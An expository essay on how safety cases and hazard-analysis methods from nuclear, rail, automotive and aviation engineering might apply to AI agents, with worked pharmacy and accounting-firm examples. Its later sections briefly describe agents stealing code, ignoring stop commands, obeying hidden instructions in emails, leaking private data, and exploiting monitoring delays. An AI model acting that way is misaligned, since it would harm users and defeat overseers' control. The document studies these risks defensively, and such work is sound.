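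Whether an AI agent is judged safe could depend on what it has access to. The reviewers draw a comparison with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The damage was so large because the update had privileged access to all those machines and the ordinary checks failed, not because anyone was cunning. One copy of a model might tidy a researcher's notes while another edits the code for Android, and a safety argument that covers the notes may be nowhere near good enough for Android.

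The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the document to decide anything. The company may therefore have settled these details privately, but that would not help an outsider check the published version.

### One pharmacy, four arguments

Each of the four possible objects would allow someone to say something about the pharmacy's agent:

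| What the argument is about | A claim it might support | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Agents built on language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in the text they read. | Any researcher |
| The model | This model cannot help a beginner to make a nerve agent, whatever tools it has. | The developer |
| The model on stated access terms | Until next June, the chance that all its users together cause a catastrophe with it is below a set limit. | The developer |
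| One deployment | The agent delays a vital medicine, with nobody noticing, less than once in 20 years. | The pharmacy, with the developer's help |

The claim about the technology is a true and useful warning that belongs in the pharmacy's list of hazards, but nobody could build an argument for safety on it.

The claim about the model is an inability argument, which says the model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues compare this to trusting a robber near a diamond because the robber is an infant. The argument holds in any realistic setting, even if the developer has lost all control of the model, so the pharmacy benefits from it without doing anything. But it doesn't help with the insulin, because a model that is very bad at chemistry can still put the wrong date on a delivery.

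If the safety case includes the terms of access to the agent, the developer can also count safeguards such as monitoring, and can cover what many customers might do collectively. But the case has to focus on catastrophes, because the developer has no way of knowing what else is at stake for each customer, such as whether a late parcel contains insulin or shampoo.

The pharmacy can do the same sort of calculation as the factory. Suppose the agent reschedules 2,000 deliveries of vital medicines a year and gets one date in every 500 wrong, which makes four mistakes a year. A pharmacist checks each day's changes and misses one mistake in a hundred, so a mistake gets through about once in 25 years. The pharmacy can count its deliveries and find out how often its pharmacist misses mistakes by planting a few wrong dates, but the developer could do neither from outside.

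This is the closest of the four to a nuclear safety case, and the one the commenter would recognise. It also takes the most work, because every deployer needs its own. Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, not including the time spent writing it, and few pharmacies could spare that much staff time.

Even a complete set of such arguments would not settle everything. Suppose 100,000 businesses each show, correctly, that their own agent has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing someone. Together they should still expect about one death every ten years. If they all rent the same model, one bad update could also cause many failures at once, as the batch of faulty bearings did with the pumps. Clymer and colleagues' framework addresses part of this problem by having the developer assess small groups of AI systems separately, then look for harm from interactions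 between the groups. A pharmacy cannot do the second step because it sees only its own agent.

The developer's argument and the pharmacy's therefore have to fit together. The developer would answer for catastrophes and for faults that affect every customer, while the pharmacy would answer for the safety of its patients. The developer would also pass on what it knew about the model, much as the valve's maker passed on its test results.

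### Borrowing another industry's record

People often recommend safety cases for AI on the strength of their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues spell out the reasoning, which they find in the work of both Buhl and Clymer:

- Fact: safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
- Premise: those industries offer useful techniques that people can translate to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
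- Condition: if nobody translates any of the relevant techniques, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

A company that called its document a safety case but skipped the hazard analysis could not cite the nuclear industry's record. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the company should call the document something else.

They expect some techniques to transfer. For example, an AI developer could keep a hazard log as easily as a railway does, recording each hazard and what people have done about it. The ALARP test could also transfer. They doubt that many quantitative methods will, and they expect formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, to be hard to apply to large neural networks. Engineers have long questioned how practical such proofs are even for simpler software.

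They also observe that older industries have mostly kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attack. This separation is awkward for a developer whose model is open to anyone with an account, because some users will try to make it misbehave. A reactor analyst can treat a pump's failure to start as random, but a flaw in the model that one user in a million would hit by accident becomes common once somebody posts instructions for triggering it.

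Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet, because a developer that drew its argument in Goal Structuring Notation would have translated one technique. Clymer and colleagues go further by modelling their framework on methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. It is more useful to ask how much transfers, and the answer depends heavily on which of the four objects the writer has chosen.

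Feakins and colleagues use a broad top claim in their worked example, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They intend it only as an illustration, but as worded it specifies no users, setting or period, and the commenter could have made the same objection to it.

A pharmacy that uses an agent to manage insulin deliveries could apply most of the analysis that nuclear plants use for a broken pipe. It could list the ways a delivery might go wrong, assume that the pharmacist is off sick on the worst possible day, and derive a rule that the agent may not move insulin unless somebody is there to check. The pharmacy could then fairly cite the nuclear industry's record in support of its safety case, however much or little that record is worth. A developer whose safety case has to cover every user could adopt most of the nuclear industry's terms but few of its calculations.

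## How do other industries assure a product before its use is known?

Many manufacturers face a milder version of the AI developer's problem. The company that made the relief valve in Building 7 didn't know who would buy it. Signalling companies sell the same equipment to several railways, and chip makers sell to car companies that haven't finished designing the car. Engineers in these industries make assumptions about how the product will be used, argue that it is safe if those assumptions hold, and leave someone to check the assumptions later. The industries differ in how much they leave open and in who checks.

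### A reactor without a site

ONR developed its Generic Design Assessment in 2006 to judge reactor designs before anyone had chosen a site or an operator. The process is voluntary, though the government expects designers to go through it. The designer writes a safety case for an imaginary site with a range of conditions, and ONR decides whether somebody could build and run the reactor safely on any real site within that range.

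One such design was the UK HPR1000, the British version of a Chinese pressurised water reactor, which its backers wanted to build at Bradwell in Essex. Its *Pre-Construction Safety Report Chapter 3 Generic Site Characteristics* (2022) describes the imaginary site. The designers collected data on three possible locations (Bradwell, Sizewell and Hinkley Point) and looked for values that would cover all of them. The resulting set of limits is called the generic site envelope.

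| Condition | Most extreme values in the envelope |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | −22°C and 48.5°C |
| Seawater temperature | −2°C and 33.5°C |
| Rain in one hour | 216 mm |
| Three-second gust of wind | 157 km/h |
| Ground acceleration in an earthquake | 0.3 times gravity |

These figures include an allowance for climate change, which adds 7°C to the highest air temperature, 5.5°C to the highest sea temperature and about a third to the rainfall. The designers could not identify a clear effect on wind, so they used their judgement and added 7 km/h.

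The Chinese original could already cope with some conditions much worse than these. The British version has a design value for wind of 288 km/h, far above the envelope. But the designers lowered the value for seawater temperature from 38°C, a figure from southern China, to 33.5°C, and the value for rain in a day from 1,320 mm to 302 mm. Anyone who wanted to build the British version somewhere hotter would need a new argument, even if the machinery were identical.

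For some hazards, the designers had to rely on averages. They didn't know which flight paths would cross the site, so they used a background rate of about 3.2 aircraft crashes per square kilometre every 100,000 years. Multiplying that rate by the plant's effective target area, roughly 0.034 square kilometres, gives about one crash in a million years.

For other hazards, even an average value would be meaningless. The designers tried to look up a value, then to calculate one, then to choose one by judgement. If none of these worked and the design could proceed without the value, they left it until the site was known. The postponed hazards include tsunamis, storm surges, dam failures, nearby industrial plants, unexploded bombs and jellyfish, which can block a power station's cooling water intake. The generic safety case therefore gives no height for a tsunami, the hazard that wrecked Fukushima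 Daiichi. This is reasonable because the height depends on the coast, but someone must make sure it is calculated once the site is known.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent five years assessing the design of the UK HPR1000 reactor. According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), more than 40 specialist inspectors worked on the last stage alone for 23 months, and the designers sent them over 3,400 documents. The designers made 95 modifications to the reactor during the assessment. ONR accepted the design in February 2022 and left 243 "assessment findings" for the future operator to resolve.

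ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) reserves findings of this kind for matters where the generic argument is good enough but will need more evidence later, so a finding doesn't necessarily mean that the designers made a mistake. The missing evidence might depend on the site, the operator's choices or tests of the finished plant. The operator must still write a site-specific safety case and get ONR's permission before starting any construction that matters to nuclear safety, but ONR won't reassess what it has already assessed unless the design changes. The acceptance lasts ten years and isn't legally binding.

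The operator therefore checks the assumptions first, and ONR checks the operator. Assumptions are easy to lose when one company records them and another has to follow them. In *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, the Environment Agency, which assesses reactors for pollution and waste, told the future operator to set up arrangements for managing the assumptions it would inherit.

A five-year assessment isn't unusual for a reactor design. *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* records that Rolls-Royce SMR, which wants to make small reactors, began its assessment in April 2022 and planned for it to take up to 57 months. An AI developer would replace its model several times in that period.

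The generic assessment leaves open some of the six things that a nuclear operator settles before arguing that its reactor is safe, namely the place and the responsible party, along with any hazards and limits that depend on them. It still requires a specific object with a specific use. ONR would refuse to assess a safety system on its own, such as a new kind of control equipment, because the regulator is "not in the position to qualify" parts that people may use "in a range of applications". A company that submits one module of a multi-reactor plant without covering how the modules affect one another can get a statement about the module but not a full design acceptance. A general-purpose model is more like the control equipment than the complete plant.

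### A railway signal and its conditions

Railway engineers accept safety arguments about parts. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026*, the latest edition of the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, covers generic products, systems that define a class of applications, and systems for specific applications. A supplier can write a separate safety case for each.

Suppose a company makes axle counters, sensors that count the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track so the signalling system can detect whether a train is still there. In its safety case for the generic product, the company argues that the sensor counts correctly on any railway that meets certain conditions, such as having no wheels smaller than 30 centimetres across.

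A second company uses these sensors in an automatic level crossing. Its generic application case covers a class of crossings, such as those on single-track lines where trains travel at up to 120 km/h. At that speed a train covers about 33 metres a second, so a sensor 1,000 metres away gives road users 30 seconds' warning. The company doesn't know where anyone will install the crossing, but it can give the buyer the formula and the speed limit.

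The specific application case covers a single crossing, say the one at Mill Lane. The engineers measure the distance to the sensor, check the wiring and look up the line's speed limit. If the railway later raises that limit to 160 km/h, the warning time falls to 22.5 seconds. The crossing's safety case is then no longer valid, even though the sensor still counts every wheel correctly.

Engineers call these requirements safety-related application conditions. Anyone who builds on another company's safety case must show that each of its conditions is met or pass it on as a condition of their own. The company that designed the level crossing, like the sensor maker, can't know which vehicles will use the line, so it passes on the sensor maker's rule about small wheels. The engineers at Mill Lane can check, and they discover that the track maintenance crew has a trolley with 25-centimetre wheels.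 They ban it from the line or find another way to detect it.

The generic cases save a lot of repeated work, but they aren't enough to get permission to run trains. Under a template from CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, a project may submit a generic product or generic application case in support, but only the application-specific case can support acceptance. An independent assessor normally reviews these cases too, and may notice a condition that the buyer has overlooked.

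*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar structure for AI. A separate argument about the general-purpose model, covering its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards on it, would sit inside a wider argument about the system that uses it. The paper also points out that descriptions of a model's dangerous capabilities usually include assumptions about the world. For example, the claim that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon assumes a beginner who wants one and can get the materials.

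Under this pattern, the developer of the pharmacy's model would write the generic product case, a software company might write a case for customer-service agents in general, and the pharmacy would write the specific case. The sensor, like the relief valve, is easier to assure because it has only one function.

### Parts for a car that doesn't exist yet

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, engineers normally start from a function of the vehicle, such as power steering. They ask how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the relevant driving situation occurs and how easily the driver could avoid an accident. The answers determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from A (least strict) to D (most strict).

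A chip maker can't do this analysis, because one customer may put its microcontroller in a steering system and another in a dashboard. The standard therefore lets the company develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company guesses which requirements a future customer would have, perhaps those for level D. It also makes assumptions about the equipment around the chip and lists them in a safety manual.

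One typical assumption is that the customer will add a watchdog, a separate circuit that detects when the chip has frozen. Suppose the manual specifies a watchdog that reacts within 50 milliseconds, and a steering company finds that its motor takes another 30 milliseconds to stop. The wheels could then turn the wrong way for 80 milliseconds. If the company's own tests show that a driver can recover from a steering error lasting up to 100 milliseconds, the chip is suitable. A car with a limit of 60 milliseconds would need a faster watchdog, a different design around the chip, or a change to the chip.

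The buyer has to do this check, and may be tempted to skip it when the chip comes with an impressive certificate. Before the first launch of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, nobody checked whether an old assumption about speed in its guidance software fit the new flight path. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. Its programmers had left one number conversion unprotected because Ariane 4's sideways speed could never get high enough to cause an error. Ariane 5 flew a different path and exceeded the limit. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

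Aviation regulators give less credit to parts assessed on their own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but consider software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Both have long researched critical computer systems, and Bloomfield was among the first to propose structured safety cases. Like Dobbe, they think nobody can judge a system's safety without considering its environment.

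Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five are describing the environment, stating what the system should do, finding the hazards, writing safety requirements, and checking that those requirements deal with the hazards. They think the developer of a general-purpose model will struggle with all five because it doesn't know the applications, and that the companies building the applications must do them instead. They suggest that model developers ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to these companies.

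The aircraft accidents they review make this division of labour look risky. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves or to the work behind them. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers hadn't properly dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the automatic system that pushed the nose down. If AI follows the same pattern, the most dangerous mistakes will occur in the steps that model developers leave to their customers, and a customer such as a pharmacy is unlikely to have the staff that an aircraft manufacturer has for this work.

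### Where may the truck drive?

Once built, a reactor stays inside its site envelope, but an automated vehicle can drive out of the conditions its engineers planned for. The vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work. A simple one might allow motorways in Texas, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 65 miles per hour. The vehicle has to monitor some of these conditions itself and, when one stops holding, do something reasonably safe, such as pulling on to the hard shoulder.

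UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for safety cases about vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led much of the work on it. The company has to define the operational design domain, argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe inside it and explain what happens if the vehicle leaves. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or list required road tests. It does list many easily forgotten problems, and the company must address each relevant one or justify leaving it out. The company must also collect measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case had stopped being true, and an independent assessor reviews the whole case.

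Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The supporting claims are that the trucks drive well when everything works, fail safely, and can withstand attack and misuse, and that the company keeps improving them and deserves trust.

In spring 2025, Aurora began driverless deliveries only between Dallas and Houston, by day and in good weather. It added night driving that July and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso in the autumn. By then it had reported 100,000 driverless miles. By early 2026 it was reporting about 250,000 and extending operations to rain and other bad weather.

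A company that works this way can reuse part of its safety argument when driving conditions change. A backup braking system that works by day should also work at night. But the claim about detecting pedestrians needs new evidence for night driving, because a loaded truck at 65 miles per hour takes roughly 160 metres to stop, and its sensors must work beyond that distance in the dark. A new road might also require evidence about dust storms or unfamiliar junctions, even if the software hasn't changed.

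The driverless miles are too few to show much about the risk of deaths. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash perhaps once or twice per 100 million miles, so a fleet of ordinary trucks would be very likely to cover 250,000 miles without one. Much of the evidence for each extension therefore has to come from simulations, test tracks, supervised driving and analysis of what could go wrong. An automated vehicle's operator largely checks its own assumptions, with help from the vehicle's sensors and, if it follows UL 4600, from an outside assessor.

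Someone also has to think of the right conditions to include. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's engineers had planned for dark junctions. The cars treat them as four-way stops, and sometimes send a request for a remote worker to check their assessment of the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to the company, but the engineers had not planned for so many simultaneous requests. Replies were slow, some cars blocked the road while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

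### Is assurance possible without a domain?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had led a hazard analysis of OpenAI's early programming model Codex, proposed borrowing the operational design domain for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Her reasoning was roughly this:

- A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and both depend on the circumstances.
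- Safety engineers therefore need a description of the circumstances before they can work out the risk.
- Developers offer general-purpose models for so many uses that no such description exists.
- Nobody can properly assess the models' risks until someone defines the conditions in which people will use them.

She thought safety engineering could still be useful for AI, and wanted somebody to write the missing description and then apply ordinary hazard analysis to it. This makes her more optimistic than Dobbe, who considers a safe general-purpose AI a contradiction in terms. Both would reject an assessment that lists a model's abilities but not what people will do with them.

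Some limits, like the bridge's 40 tonnes, can be set without knowing the domain. If the payment software blocks spending above £50 a day, the agent will cost its owner at most £18,250 a year in direct payments, whatever the owner's business. But the agent can also cause other losses. To estimate those, the owner has to know what the agent's mistakes would do, so Khlaaf's argument applies again.

The argument is therefore convincing for most everyday harms, but it does not show whether a developer could write a useful description for an agent it sells to everybody.

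### A trial list for an agent

Suppose the developer that supplies the pharmacy's agent tries to write such a description, in the form of conditions like the signalling company's. It will send the same list to thousands of customers. Some of the conditions are easy to enforce:

| Condition | What would check it | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only the order system and the delivery calendar. | Software that refuses all other commands | Yes |
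| It spends no more than £50 a day. | The payment account | Yes |
| It changes no more than 20 orders an hour. | A counter | Yes |
| The customer runs the version of the model that the developer tested. | A version number, if the developer keeps old versions available | Usually |
| Only trained staff give it instructions. | Logins and training records | Partly |
| A competent person reviews every change that could hurt someone. | A record of who pressed "approve" | Partly |
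| Nobody asks it for medical advice. | A filter that judges the wording | Partly |
| Users bring only the kinds of task that the developer tested. | Nothing reliable | No |

Anyone can measure the conditions at the top, just as anyone can measure the temperature of the sea without understanding how a reactor works. The conditions lower down require someone to interpret what people mean. A log can show that an employee pressed "approve" but not that she read the page first. The filter for medical advice will detect "How many tablets should I take?" but may miss a medical question that a customer asks in the middle of a complaint about her parcel.

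The last condition fails because nobody has a complete list of kinds of task, or a good way to classify a given request. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm going away, so please send both months' tablets together." The agent can do this by moving one delivery, which is the kind of task the developer tested. But if the tablets are dangerous in an overdose, the pharmacy may have spread out the deliveries on purpose, and moving one is a medical decision. The request satisfies every condition that software can easily enforce, and nothing in its wording would trigger the filter.

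The developer could have the agent itself recognise unsuitable tasks, much as a truck's sensors detect rain. But a model that misinterprets a request may also misjudge whether the request is allowed. A separate filter would help if it didn't make the same mistakes. Users also have reasons to get around the filter, whereas people have little reason to trick a truck's rain sensors.

The agent would also need a safe way to stop, as a car has in the hard shoulder. If it stops halfway through a job because it discovers that it shouldn't be doing it, it may leave 150 customers on the old delivery schedule and 150 on the new one, with some getting two parcels and others none. Its designers could save the original schedule before each job so that the agent could restore it, but the agent couldn't take back an email it had already sent.

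Even the conditions marked "yes" vary in how much they rule out. A safety engineer can learn a lot about what the agent can do from a list of two narrow tools. If one of the permitted tools is a terminal, the list is just as easy to check but rules out very little.

### Is a rough boundary good enough?

Engineers can define a domain without describing every situation inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers define a region in which a system stays safe and add a simple, separate guard to keep the system there. A nuclear plant's protection system checks quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. It doesn't need details of conditions throughout the core, because an operator can argue that the fuel will be safe while those few measurements stay within limits.

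The same approach could work for an agent whenever it can do harm only through something that software can measure, like money or the number of orders changed. Engineers would need to show that no request could do serious damage without crossing a limit. For the pharmacy, a rule against the agent moving any medicine on a list of dangerous ones would cover the customer who wants two months' tablets, whatever reason she gives. A pharmacist could write that list in an afternoon, but the developer couldn't write lists for all its customers, since a law firm would need a list of court deadlines and a farm would need something else.

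Advice is harder to measure. An agent can give dangerously wrong advice in one sentence without spending money or using tools, so limits on spending or orders would not stop it. The developer has only the filter, which estimates meaning and can be wrong.

Customers might also complain that limiting a general-purpose agent to a domain removes their reason for buying it. Aurora's approach suggests a partial answer. Its trucks may have been able to drive at night in spring 2025, but the company hadn't yet finished its argument that they could do so safely. The pharmacy could start its agent on deliveries of shampoo, collect evidence for a few months and then decide whether to let it handle insulin. It would keep the same model and extend the agent's permissions as the safety argument improved.

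Aurora could do this because it decided where its trucks went. A developer that opens an agent to the public can still decide which tools it provides and how much the agent may spend, but users will choose the tasks from the first day.

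## Can an agent's hazards be listed in advance?

The pharmacy's developer thought to limit the agent to 20 changed orders an hour only because someone had already imagined it changing thousands by mistake. Engineers have systematic methods for identifying such hazards, but each method requires them to know something about the system first, and some of that knowledge is hard to get for an agent.

### Four ways to look for trouble

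In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's drawings and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to what should happen at each point. At the pipe into the tank in Building 7, "more" could mean too much pressure, and "reverse" could mean air flowing back into the compressor.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with how each part could fail, such as a relief valve jamming shut, and work out the effects. In a fault tree, they start with one unwanted event, such as a death beside the tank, and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP and FMEA among the strategies that people could use on language models without estimating probabilities.

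These methods can miss accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and shook slightly, as its designers expected. Sensors in the feet detected the vibration and sent a brief signal, as they should have. The computer registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, so the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

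Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
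4. Look for reasons why each of these might happen.

| Method | What the analyst needs to know first | What is hard to know for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | What should happen at each point | The right behaviour on an unfamiliar task |
| FMEA | The parts and how each can fail | The ways a model can fail |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event and its possible causes | Some of the causes, and how often most of them occur |
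| STPA | The losses, who controls what, and what they can see | The losses and circumstances of customers the developer has never met |

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they describe, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, which is a reason to discount this claim somewhat. But engineers had trouble applying the older methods to software well before AI agents existed. Teikari (2014) compared all four methods for the systems that monitor and control nuclear plants.

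### An agent in an accountant's office

Suppose three accountants give an agent tools for sending email, changing files and running code. They want to avoid three losses: leaking a client's financial information, destroying records they can't replace, and missing a client's tax deadline.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the first loss, one hazard is an outgoing message that contains one client's data and another person's address. The accountants then draw the controls. They give the agent tasks and can stop it, the agent operates the tools, and the accountants see only a summary at the end. The third step gives them this table:

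| Command | Missing | Given when it shouldn't be | Badly timed | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends an email | Nobody tells a client that a form is missing | Mrs Shah's tax return goes to Mr Shah | A reminder goes out before the agent checks the inbox | Reminders continue for weeks after the client replies |
| Agent changes a file | An old address stays in the records | The agent overwrites the only copy of a receipt | The agent edits a return after the client signs it | The agent stops halfway through renaming a folder |
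| Agent runs code | The nightly backup doesn't run | A script deletes a folder that looks like a duplicate | The backup runs after the deletion | A script keeps running all weekend |
| Accountant stops the agent | Nobody notices that anything is wrong | Someone interrupts a filing on deadline day | The emails have already gone | Someone restarts the agent before fixing the fault |

The last step is to look for reasons why Mrs Shah's return might go to Mr Shah. The agent might confuse two people with the same surname, or a stranger might have hidden an instruction in an email. Or Mrs Shah might have written, two years before her divorce, "Please send everything to my husband." In that case the agent has followed a genuine instruction from a client, and an analyst who looked only for malfunctions could easily miss the problem. The firm needs software that checks each recipient against the client's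 current record, and the accountants need to see who received what.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for an agent that moves clashing meetings, using tools that list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to a colleague, even though nobody attacked the agent and each tool worked as intended.

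Doshi and colleagues identify losses by asking what each affected person values, then counting whatever goes against it as a loss. For example, a leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late email is a loss because other people at a meeting value prompt news. They chose an agent with a single task because they think a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements.

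### Too many routes to count

If an agent has ten tools and takes five actions, using one tool for each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 208 eight-hour days. This count ignores what the agent does with each tool, so an email that says "thanks" and an email that contains a client's bank details count as the same action. If each tool could receive just 100 different inputs, there would be 1,000 choices at every step and a million billion sequences of five actions.

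The accountants' table grows much more slowly because it has four boxes per command, however long the sequences are. Ten tools would need 40 boxes. But a command may be safe in one situation and unsafe in another, so a single box may need a great many entries.

Reactors also have too many combinations to list. For a plant with 1,000 valves and pumps, each either working or broken, the number of possible states has 302 digits. Nuclear analysts deal with this by grouping failures. In the broken-pipe analysis, they calculated the worst size of break and could treat the milder ones as covered.

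Groups like these are hard to find for an agent. Engineers can calculate which breaks are worse than others, but there is no similar scale for requests. The pharmacy customer's request for "both months' tablets together" looks almost identical to a harmless one.

### Starting from the harm

The usual way round this is to choose a short list of unacceptable outcomes and reason back from each to what would have to be true for it to happen. The accountants might write this for their first loss:

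- The agent sends a client's private finances to a stranger. This requires all of the following:
  - The agent can read the client's data.
  - At least one of its tools can carry data out of the office.
  - Nothing stops the transfer.

Say the firm's agent now has ten tools, three of which can send data outside. Of the 100,000 five-step sequences, 16,807 (7⁵) never use those three tools, and the other 83,193 use at least one. The accountants don't need to read any of them. If software reliably stops those three tools from sending client data outside, every sequence that would have leaked it fails, including longer ones that nobody has thought of. The list of harms can therefore be short even though the number of possible sequences is unlimited.

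This only works if the accountants know every way data can leave the firm. The file tool may save to a folder that the firm shares with a client, which would be a fourth way, and the tool that runs code could create more.

The accountants also get no protection against a harm that nobody listed, such as bad tax advice or an accountant who gradually stops reading the returns before signing them. They can't estimate the probability of a harm either, because they have no record of how often an agent confuses two clients, whereas the factory knew how often the valve jammed and could estimate the chance of a death.

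Computers can do some of the searching. Doshi and colleagues built a simplified model of their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for checking software designs. Alloy quickly found a leak when the agent had no rules. After they added rules, it found none in sequences up to the set length. But the check relies on correct labels. If someone had marked the clinic appointment as public, the search would have treated the email to the colleague as safe.

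AI developers also start from a few very bad outcomes when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that developers' safety policies mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. A list made this way depends heavily on who takes part.

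### How bad does a harm have to be?

Clymer and colleagues restrict their analysis to catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues, at York, question where a hazard begins under such a definition. Their example is goal misspecification, in which a developer gives an AI system a goal that differs from what people wanted. They ask who decides whether this counts as a hazard, and whether it counts only once it causes billions in damage, once somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only if the system is superintelligent and scheming.

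They point out that safety engineers traditionally consider physical and environmental harm, and increasingly some psychological harm. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could harm many users without causing a catastrophe.

STPA's definitions answer part of this. The size of the damage is part of the loss, while the hazard is the dangerous state that comes before it. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas out to sea. Similarly, an agent is in a hazardous state if it is pursuing a goal nobody intended and nobody can stop it, whatever damage follows. The definitions don't settle who chooses which losses count. Leveson and Thomas would let managers, regulators or customers choose, but Mrs Shah is a customer of the accountants, and the AI developer has never heard of her.

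There is a reasonable case for concentrating on catastrophes, since analysts have limited time. Mylius argues that if they already know which hazards worry them most, they should work on preventing those before trying to cover everything. However, small accidents can have the same causes as large ones, so an analyst who records only catastrophes would miss useful warnings. If an agent ignores a stop command while renaming folders, the firm loses an hour, but the same fault in an agent that controls thousands of computers could be disastrous.

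Habli and colleagues, also at York, consider a much wider range of harms. They call their approach the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. The writer balances the argument by weighing safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves, and integrates it by connecting the ethical and social claims to the engineering. The writer grounds it by tying technical results, such as a model's test scores, to particular hazards and safety requirements.

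The main claim of the top-level ethical argument is that the benefits, remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone affected. The arguments about the system and its models support this claim. A system would fail if some group faced the risks but got none of the benefits.

One of their examples is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. It has to watch them while they are undressed, it controls their curtains and heating, and it can contact a support team. The concerns listed for it include dignity and privacy as well as injury. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would find almost no hazards to list for this robot.

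Another example is a satellite that detects wildfires. Its two listed hazards are a missed fire and a false alarm. For missed fires, the designers require the system to detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate them to within 200 metres and warn the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. They allow no more false alarms than the existing service's average of 52 a month.

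Habli and colleagues also want a separate argument for believing that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete, covering how the team produced, reviewed and updated it. This would be valuable for any agent. But the satellite only looks for fires, and an agent that can also send email would have many more than two hazards. They also acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into specific requirements.

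### What analysts have found so far

Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an agent that helps researchers inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then worked through a few unsafe commands in detail. Some of the causes he found were technical, such as nobody checking that a memory reset had worked. Others were organisational; for example, the security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers wanted to finish a project.

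Testing the model alone would probably not reveal either problem. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His study is good evidence that a systematic search can find causes an unstructured one misses, but weak evidence that STPA is the best way to search.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a fictional AI company based on real companies' publications. They decided against fault trees and FMEA because people might lose control of an agent gradually, without a broken part or a clear first event. They also rejected HAZOP because it assumes a clear intention at each point and doesn't allow for an adversary.

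They used STPA together with two related methods. With the first, which is designed to find gaps in a written plan, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the published policies named someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. With STPA, they found ways that a correct order to stop the agent could arrive too late. If monitoring is delayed by 30 minutes and the agent acts every five seconds, it can take 360 actions before anyone sees the first.

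The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding problems that build up from ordinary variations in people's work, even when no one makes an obvious mistake. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to confirm the explanation. After months of this, reviewers judge the agent's new code against its earlier code. When the company upgrades the model, the monitors may still have settings chosen for the old one.

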